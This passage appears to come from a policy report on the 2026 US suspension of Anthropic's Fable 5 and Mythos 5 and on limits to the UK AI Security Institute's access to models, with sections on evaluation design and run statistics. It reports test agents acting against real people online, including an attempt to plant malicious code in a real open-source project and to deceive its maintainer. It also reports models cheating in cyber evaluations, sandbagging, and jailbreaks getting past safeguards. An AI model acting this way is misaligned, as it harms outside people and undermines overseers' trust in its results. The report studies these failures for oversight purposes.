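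The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The order also covered AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised that even if access returned, companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products might have to find out which foreign employees or contractors could reach it indirectly, for instance through a programming tool that passed on their requests. An American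 testing group with a few foreign staff would have had to make the same checks.

The government acted after learning that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the weakness grave and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that no safeguards are perfect, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

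Neither side published its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the weakness was. The government issued no such order for rival models, which led some people to suspect a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused contract terms the Pentagon wanted (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But two weeks after the order on Anthropic's models, the government also got OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests it had wider worries about what the newest models could do.

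The government relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own. The list had more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A British engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use the model again, but foreign governments, including Britain's, still had to wait. The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

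On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but the second letter didn't explain what that meant. Other developers therefore still didn't know what would persuade Commerce to restore a model after shutting it down.

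### The legal case for the order and against it

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an export poses an unacceptable risk of serving the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

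The second provision is about the spies of a few hostile countries, which makes it an odd basis for Commerce to stop a British hospital, a Canadian programmer or AISI from using a model. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Commerce also didn't explain in its letter which military intelligence uses the models would make possible.

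Four House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, challenged the process in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed section 4817 required. They also asked which tests it had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, and what would make it lift the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that Commerce had not carried out an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). In such a review, experts from other agencies might have noticed that the order would also cut off allied testers.

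Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells litigation software and has staff in Canada, sued the government over the order on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. The company had built its product on Fable 5. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that a model and its answers are informational materials, which the sanctions law protects.

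Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. American judges can continue with a case if the government could easily repeat what it did. Lutnick reserved the right to change the controls in his second letter, which would help Legion argue that this applies here. If the court drops the case, the main question may stay open, as it did in the Netherlands after Fouchier received his export licence for the bird-flu paper.

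Supporters of the order had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If officials believed that foreigners could soon use a dangerous capability, they could stop access first and debate the technical details later, as Loveless suggested in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export law has long applied to software and knowledge as well as goods. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

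Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual support for the military intelligence ground. Semafor also reported American concern that a Mythos partner, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. That concern would justify removing the partner or requiring a licence for it, but the government cut off everyone else abroad too.

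The government therefore had a stronger case about the danger than about its legal authority. Its authority to control exports of the model weights seems plausible, but Anthropic wasn't sending the weights abroad. Its claim that it can also control remote use conflicts with its own published advice, and no court has upheld the claim.

A published rule would be easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a holding category on its control list, meant for products it hasn't yet classified, and state the technical threshold at which a model needs a licence. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed one, and the British government could ask for an exemption before a launch. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

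### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to give other users in the US and abroad access as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with industry, including Anthropic, but did not say whether the institute had the model.

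AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, so at first only Anthropic seemed to have changed its practice. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg on 25 September.

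A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies," and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy probably also explains why Mythos 5.1 was withheld, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement about working with officials. It is less clear how AISI came to test GPT-6 Astra. American agencies may have finished with that model sooner, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

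The reason given has some merit. A model that finds many software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and every extra organisation that holds the model could leak it. But AISI might find and report flaws in software that Americans use, and a delay deprives the developer of a second opinion on its safeguards before release. AISI's own accident in July, when its agents acted against real people and organisations, would have been a better reason for caution than the companies' nationality.

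According to Kelly, the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. AISI could presumably use the public versions like any other customer. But if the companies complied, AISI lost the chance to test the models before release, and lost access to any versions with fewer safeguards that the companies would have provided.

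British officials said little in public, though AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met in New York on the day of the launches, but neither government has said whether they discussed the matter.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. The Straits Times noted that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately answer questions from Reuters, so it remained unclear whether American agencies would still expect to finish their tests first. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher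 AI security and international regulation.

The reversal seems to have lasted, at least for OpenAI. AISI's December results came from non-public versions of two OpenAI models, without their cyber safeguards. The results are not evidence about Anthropic's restricted models.

### Whether AISI should depend on goodwill

The September request revived the argument about whether AISI needs a legal right to obtain models. Until then, voluntary access had worked well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and had recruited top technical staff for less than companies pay. A developer that wants AISI's help has reason to provide more than a law would require, including time with its engineers and versions of the model with the safeguards off.

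This arrangement depends on the developer being free to cooperate, and in September it wasn't, or at least had good reason to think it wasn't. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should do more work that doesn't depend on it. They propose that AISI help develop the British industry that tests and certifies AI systems. Its free testing software, Inspect, could become a common standard for these firms, and AISI could help write the requirements for testing in sensitive public services. They also want AISI to study ways of verifying facts about AI systems and tracing what AI agents do, because a country that isn't an AI superpower could act as an honest broker on these subjects.

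Their plan would keep AISI useful, and they recognise the danger of spreading its staff too thin. But the plan would only partly replace early access. If ministers wanted to know in September what an American model due for release in October could do to British networks, a better standard for British testing firms wouldn't be enough. The firms would also need access to the model.

Other critics want a law that compels developers to share. The parliamentary committee that listed the gap and the business secretary who rejected mandatory tests disagreed mainly about how companies would respond. A British law could put pressure on a reluctant developer, but it couldn't make the White House withdraw a request, which was the obstacle in September. If Commerce issued another order like the one in June, a company would have to choose between British penalties and American criminal charges, and it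 would almost certainly obey the American order.

Britain could deal with that risk more directly by negotiating a standing exemption. Lutnick's second letter shows that Commerce can exempt named organisations and their foreign staff from an order at short notice. BIS has also eased controls for Britain before, dropping licence requirements in April 2024 for many defence-related exports to Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact. An exemption for AISI could specify how the institute must store models and results, and who may see them. The US government could still cancel it, but would have to do so openly enough for Britain to object.

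An exemption would protect access only against export orders. To cover informal requests too, the two governments would have to agree on a timetable, for example that AISI receives a model no more than a week after American agencies do. The US government could then secure its own systems first, and AISI, its closest testing partner, would not have to learn from a newspaper that it had lost access.

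### A legal order and an informal request

The order and the request gave people outside the government very different chances to object.

| | The June order | The September request |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Who lost access | All foreign persons by law, and everyone in practice | AISI, before the US review |
| Who could contest it | Anthropic, and customers who lost access | Mainly the developers, by refusing |
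| How the public found out | Anthropic announced it the same day | Politico reported it from unnamed sources |
| How it ended | Lutnick withdrew it publicly after 18 days | The Telegraph reported the reversal 17 days after Politico's story |

A company that receives an order can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is hard because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency. The company generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A customer like Legion can make the same arguments if it has suffered a loss. AISI would have difficulty suing because it is part of a foreign government and has no right to the model, so Britain would normally complain through diplomats.

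A court has almost nothing to review when the government only makes a request. The developer can refuse, but it will hesitate if it has recently seen Commerce shut down a competitor's models or its own. Nobody else has much standing to complain. AISI loses only access that the developer was free to withhold, and the developer can describe the decision as its own.

The public noticed the June order because customers lost a product they were using. That was partly luck, since Commerce doesn't publish is-informed letters and customers wouldn't have noticed one about a model still in development. An informal request about an unreleased model is just as hard to detect from outside.

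Outsiders can still look for indirect signs. The most useful source is the system card, in which a developer reports a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. If a developer's cards usually list AISI among the testers and a new one does not, someone should ask why. Other signs are a launch limited to American organisations and a long gap in AISI's published results. None of these shows whether the developer, the US government or AISI itself was responsible, since AISI may just have been too busy. A developer could remove most of the doubt by stating in each system card which governments received the model, when they received it, and whether any government had asked the developer to withhold it from another.

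## Testing an unreleased model in two countries

A government institute with permission to test a model can still learn little if it has too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test in 2025. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. If two countries test the same model, they also have to make their tests similar enough to compare the results.

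### What testers need from the developer

Testers learn much more when a model succeeds at a task than when it fails. If a model breaks into a test network, that sets a lower bound on its ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. If it doesn't break in, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, or the testers may have written a poor prompt or run out of time. Much of what testers request from a developer helps them rule out those other explanations.

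Two institutes that want to compare scores need to test the same version of the model. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and Charnock and colleagues note that it may change significantly during a 20-day test. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed one of AISI's simulated attacks twice as often as the version AISI tested first. The developer should also keep the tested version available after the launch so that either institute can repeat a test.

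To find out what a model can do, testers also need a version that won't refuse. Switching off the filters around the model may not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced hacking requests without its filters, because of its training. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, avoids this problem. Access to the model's chain of thought also helps, since it may show whether the model was unable or unwilling to do a task. But to check whether the safeguards work, testers need the version that customers will get, so a full assessment requires both versions.

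With three weeks or less, testers can usually run their existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses. They seldom have time to design a test for the particular model, or to fix and rerun a test that failed for technical reasons.

The developer can save testers some of that time by telling them which dangerous subjects were in the training data, so they know where to look first. Testers also need to know what tools and standing instructions the released product will have, because a model that can run programs is more dangerous than the same model answering questions in a chat window.

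Finally, the developer's own test results give outsiders something to check theirs against. An institute that gets a much lower score than the developer has probably failed to bring out the model's full ability. Developers don't always share these results in detail. OpenAI once told METR, the Californian non-profit, that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. This was better than nothing, but METR would have needed OpenAI's results to check it.

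### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort all this into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What the access could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, with or without safeguards; try versions from earlier in training | Standing instructions and tools; dangerous subjects in the training data; how the safeguards work; brief statements about its own tests | Harmful answers and an outline of the safeguards |
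| AL2 | Train the model further on their own data; see how likely it was to choose each word; see how the filters respond | Settings used in the released product; how the company ran its own tests | Clues to the model's size and design; ways round the safeguards |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations; test the filters separately | Detailed contents of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; the filters' exact thresholds | Training methods and possibly some of the weights |

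The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more.

The main advantage of AL2 over AL1 is precision. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 500 attempts, a tester at AL1 may have to ask hundreds of times to see it, while a tester at AL2 can calculate the chance of that answer directly from the model's probabilities. Testers at AL2 can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. However, someone can work out parts of a model's design from its probabilities, and a dataset for training away its refusals would be useful to a criminal if it leaked.

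AL3 might help testers detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. AISI compared ten ways of detecting it in a 2025 study. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a model with secret weights as of January 2026. Developers could reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the weights on their own machines or having testers work at the company's offices. Temporary accounts and a log of everything the testers do would also help.

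Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They think companies could offer AL2 today. That seems reasonable for many models, though they relied on public information about current practice, and the Code can be read in other ways. By their standard, the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short even for AL1.

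The levels mostly describe how much testers can learn about a model, which is only part of the danger. In July 2026, AISI's agents acted against real people after testers switched off the filters, which is possible at AL1, and connected the agents to the internet. An agent with an internet connection can do harm even if the testers know nothing about its internal workings.

The higher levels also raise a legal problem when a British institute tests an American model. US export law is least likely to apply to a tester in London who only asks the model questions. A model's internal calculations and design details look more like the technology the law was written to control, so a developer would probably want legal advice before offering AISI AL3.

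Scheduling the tests is also difficult. President Trump's June order lets US agencies have a model for up to 30 days, or about 21 business days, before the developer's "trusted partners" get it. If AISI started when those 30 days ended and took 20 business days, the two reviews would last nearly two months. Few companies would wait that long, so AISI would have to rush its tests or run them alongside the US agencies' tests.

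Even tests just before release may come too late for some dangers. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, and their test of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. AISI had explained in October that it was concentrating on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, and the choice of models fitted that practice.

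The institutes divided the work by running separate, complementary tests, then published the results together. This saved considerable work by letting each use questions it had already prepared. AISI said its own collection of tests had taken thousands of hours to build. But results from separate tests are harder to combine than results from repeated runs of the same test. If one institute finds a model good at hacking and the other doesn't, the model may simply be better at the first institute's questions.

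The most worrying results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were in biology. With specialised software, the model matched and at times outperformed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. This ability could help someone alter a dangerous microbe, but it is only one part of making a weapon, and the software doesn't provide an expert's laboratory skill.

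AISI also tried to get round the model's safeguards using jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. In most cases, jailbreaks that anyone could find online worked. AISI noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* later reported that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks.

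Raconteur reported that o1's cybersecurity risks were similar to those of the comparison model, apparently OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The two were also nearly equal in technical areas such as biological research, while o1 did worse at general reasoning and coding. But o1 had problems with reliability and with using the testers' software tools, which makes its low scores hard to interpret. A model that can't use a tool properly may do much better once somebody fixes the problem.

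Charnock and colleagues cite the o1 report to support their view that testers could reach clearer conclusions with more time. Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are far behind current ones. But they showed that two governments could test a company's unreleased model and publish the findings together, within five months of the American institute signing its first access agreements.

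### Joint work since 2024

By September 2025 the two institutes were working together on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. The companies gave them non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked, and AISI said this access had helped its tests. Charnock and colleagues add that the institutes could try several versions of the companies' filters, see the scores the filters gave particular requests, and read about known weaknesses. They class some of this access as AL2 in their scheme.

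Safeguards are a good subject for this kind of cooperation because both governments want them to work and a company can fix a weakness as soon as either institute reports it.

The institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after its Chinese developer had released it, so they didn't need early access. The test showed that the partnership still worked, but not that the Americans would share an unreleased American model. By then the institutes had at least one company in common, Microsoft. On 5 May, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities, and CAISI announced its own agreement with the company.

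The wider international network has also tried dividing up the work. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the cybersecurity tests. The participants were more interested in problems with the testing methods than in the models' scores. In July 2026 the network completed its first shared guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

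Common methods matter most when two institutes disagree. Before either concludes that the other is wrong, they should check that they tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards, tools and computing limit. They should also read the records of the runs, because one institute may have counted a success that the other would reject as cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations. If the institutes still disagree, they may have run the model too few times.

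### How much ten runs can tell

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its hacking ability, show how large this last problem can be. In April 2026 AISI gave the model a set of capture-the-flag exercises, including expert-level ones that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at the expert-level exercises. AISI ran each model five times and let it use up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

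AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The test was easier because setting off security alerts carried no penalty.

A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported. It also completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial site where the first version had failed, in 3 of 10 runs. Anthropic had given this version to its partners, so AISI's April figures understated the capabilities that some users already had or would soon have.

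It is tempting to say that the newer version was twice as good at The Last Ones. But a model that succeeds half the time will sometimes succeed in 3 of 10 runs and sometimes in 6, just as a fair coin doesn't always land heads five times in ten. A confidence interval gives a range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method is a common way of calculating one from a small number of runs. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is

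(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* is 1.96.

A result of 3 successes in 10 runs is consistent with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and 6 in 10 with a rate of about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap widely, so a rate of 45%, for example, fits both results.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference isn't due to chance, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two versions were equally good and had 9 successes between them in 20 runs, chance would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in success rate, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. The newer version was probably better, especially given its success on Cooling Tower, but ten runs of each are too few to show by how much.

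Two institutes could narrow the range by pooling their runs. In the table, the success rates are assumed to stay at 30% and 60% as the number of runs increases.

| Runs of each version | Older version, 95% interval | Newer version, 95% interval | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as AISI ran | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% | −12 to +60 |
| 20, or 10 in each country | 15% to 52% | 39% to 78% | −1 to +54 |
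| 40, or 20 in each country | 18% to 45% | 45% to 74% | +8 to +48 |
| 100, or 50 in each country | 22% to 40% | 50% to 69% | +16 to +42 |

If CAISI had matched AISI's ten runs of each version, the result would still not quite have ruled out the possibility that the newer version was no better. With 20 runs in each country, the institutes could be fairly confident that it was better, but not that it was twice as good.

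The cost of extra runs shouldn't be a serious obstacle. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. AISI put a long attempt with Opus at about $85, so at five times that price, 40 runs with Mythos Preview would cost roughly $17,000, a small sum even for CAISI. Time with the model and staff to read the results are probably harder to find.

Pooling results makes sense only if both institutes run the same test on the same version of the model under the same conditions. If CAISI used a different network, it would instead learn whether the model's skill carries over to a network that AISI didn't build, which is also useful. The institutes might do best to share one test, to get a more precise result, and keep their other tests separate.

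They can also learn more from each run by averaging the number of steps completed. Counting only complete attacks treats a run that stopped at step 31 the same as one that stopped at step 2. Some tests also need fewer runs than others. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already clear.

Running a test more times doesn't help when it has become too easy. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached the limits of the tests, according to The Decoder. AISI could tell that both models had beaten the trend, but not by how much or whether the trend had changed.

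### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI therefore built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company with stronger security controls. Its builders reviewed the design for ways attackers might get in and didn't deliberately leave a way through. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether a model could find and use an attack path on its own. This design also reduces the chance that a model succeeds by reproducing a published solution.

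GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and a computer fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). For comparison, AISI also ran an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

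A dozen runs can be enough when a model succeeds every time, so chance is a much smaller concern here than with Mythos Preview. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 76% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs, and about 74% to 100% for 11 in 11.

The test conditions matter more than the number of runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the simulation had no security team to notice the attack and respond. Thesis9 reported that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More runs wouldn't correct the error, since each would start with the same advantage. AISI would have to fix the network and test the models again.

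If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start from the error and still failed every time, the newer models are clearly much better at this kind of attack. But it is uncertain whether they could have broken in without that head start. The test also can't show how they would do against a company whose staff are watching for intruders, which is probably what a bank or hospital most wants to know.

A second institute could help catch setup errors, but not by copying AISI's network exactly, because it would copy the errors too. It could build its own version from the same specification or have its staff inspect AISI's network before the test. In either case, AISI would have to share details of a test that it has good reason to keep private.

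So far, AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test models from other companies in the future.

### AISI's accident and its new precautions

A test can also harm people outside it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old simulated network with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI noticed on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It disclosed the incident on 4 August.

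AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

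Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, which suggests that Mythos 5 was far more prone to this. But most of Mythos 5's actions came from one connected episode, and some agents used what an earlier one had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere, and the interval calculations for Mythos Preview would be wrong here.

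AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They hadn't broken out of its isolated test systems. AISI said this was common practice among testers. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond what the testers intended. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

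AISI had taken some care with security. Earlier in July, it had used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes. But such a search is unlikely to flag a setting that the testers chose on purpose.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before it resumed them. It described them in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

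- **Tighter control of internet access.** Testers must now justify giving a model access to the internet, instead of allowing it by default.
- **Monitoring during the test.** AISI's security team had spotted the July incident through general monitoring of its systems. The new monitoring watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Safer test design.** Testers must assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that a model can solve the task in the way they intend.

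On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. It had completed only the first phase of the work, with help from the NCSC. AISI had still tested GPT-6 Astra during the pause, in early September.

Less internet access makes a test less realistic, and the model may score lower than it would for a real attacker. AISI can partly avoid this by simulating the outside world. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations where the model could attack software that other programs depend on without affecting any real project. AISI reported that the model made such attacks without being asked more often than earlier OpenAI models did. However, a simulation's usefulness depends on how well it imitates the internet, and AISI has said it can't yet be certain when the agents in July understood that their actions were real.

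The accident gives both governments a practical reason to maintain two institutes that can do this work. When AISI paused its most dangerous tests, a well-equipped American partner could have run them instead. But AISI and CAISI could easily share weaknesses if they use the same software and practices, as many testers did with internet access. Each should therefore have the other inspect its precautions before a developer sends either a model with the safeguards off.

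## Working with university researchers

A government tester can report a dangerous finding to ministers without ever publishing it, but a university researcher who did the same would get little career credit, because academic jobs and grants depend largely on published papers. A doctoral student also has to write a thesis that examiners can read. Governments and developers still need academics, because no institute can employ a specialist in every family of viruses.

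Researchers' nationalities also make sharing difficult. A research group may have members from a dozen countries, and under the American deemed-export rule a university may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to some of them. Universities seldom require security clearance for a job, though government institutes can.

Few universities have secure rooms and computers for this kind of work, though they can set them up when a funder insists. Since 25 January 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required researchers to keep certain human genetic data on systems that meet a federal security standard. The University of California, San Diego, warns its researchers on a form titled *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* that it can't approve a request for the data until their systems comply. A laboratory that wanted to store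 the full results of a dangerous test would probably face a similar delay.

### How academics get access

Developers can work with academics most directly by letting them use a model before release. In late 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to use its next models, according to its *Early access for safety testing*. It suggested that they design new tests, or demonstrate under controlled conditions how a model could cause serious harm that existing tools couldn't. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI said the programme didn't replace its formal testing, for which it used outside companies and the British and American institutes.

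For biologists, the problem is often that the released model refuses to discuss their ordinary work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. This version gives more detailed answers on subjects where the same knowledge can help or harm, but still blocks help with weapons. It suits someone developing a vaccine but is much less useful for measuring how far the model could help an attacker.

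Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, has a similar arrangement. Scientists can apply to use restricted search terms and genetic sequences on its platform, and a review may take up to 30 days, according to its *Request for Research Access*. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argued for this kind of two-tier access. The article estimated that only a few hundred virologists came from the top programmes, whereas AI models could offer comparable skills to hundreds of millions of people. It recommended that developers filter such answers on virology by default and lift the filters for researchers who could show that their work was beneficial.

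OpenAI's largest academic programme gives researchers free use of unrestricted models such as GPT-5.6, which was already on sale when the programme began in summer 2026. OpenAI plans to reach 100,000 people through 2027, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Applicants prove that they work at a research university and describe their research.

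An academic can also join a government institute for a time, or hold posts at both the institute and a university. AISI's large study of political persuasion has ten authors, two of whom gave both AISI and the University of Oxford as their affiliations. Such a researcher can use the institute's computers and its agreements with developers, so the university doesn't need a secure facility of its own. However, the researcher may have to leave some findings behind when the post ends.

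Government grants and contracts pay for research but don't usually include access to unreleased models. The persuasion study ran partly on Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that tests AI models' knowledge of biology, won a research contract from CAISI and a share of one from the EU AI Office. A university group with similar funding would still have to ask a developer for any unreleased model it wanted to study.

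Academics can receive restricted data under an agreement, or contribute without receiving anything secret. For example, SecureBio pays biologists to write test questions and then runs the test itself. The biologists don't need access to the model or to each other's questions, which avoids most problems with researchers' nationality and data storage.

The rules on publication are much less clear than the rules on access:

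| Route | Who vets the researcher | What may be published | Who reviews the draft | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early-access and life-science programmes | OpenAI; for life science, it vets the institution | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule |
| Joint post at AISI | AISI and the university, as employers | In the persuasion study, the paper, code and materials | A research assurance board at AISI approved that study | Not public; the board could presumably have refused approval |
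| Government grant or contract | The funder | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The funder, if the contract allows it |
| Restricted data from the protein-design study | A committee of biosecurity experts | Findings that respect the non-disclosure terms | No published rule | Depends on the user's agreement |

SecureBio's rules for its own tests are a better model for universities. SecureBio sends its report to the developer before publication. The developer can identify confidential business information for removal but has no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio itself removes dangerous details, using a list of hazardous subjects and advice from academics, governments and civil society. It then tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions. These rules treat trade secrets separately from information that could endanger the public, which Navaie's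 disclosure ladder doesn't clearly do.

### Redesigned proteins and the Geneva data store

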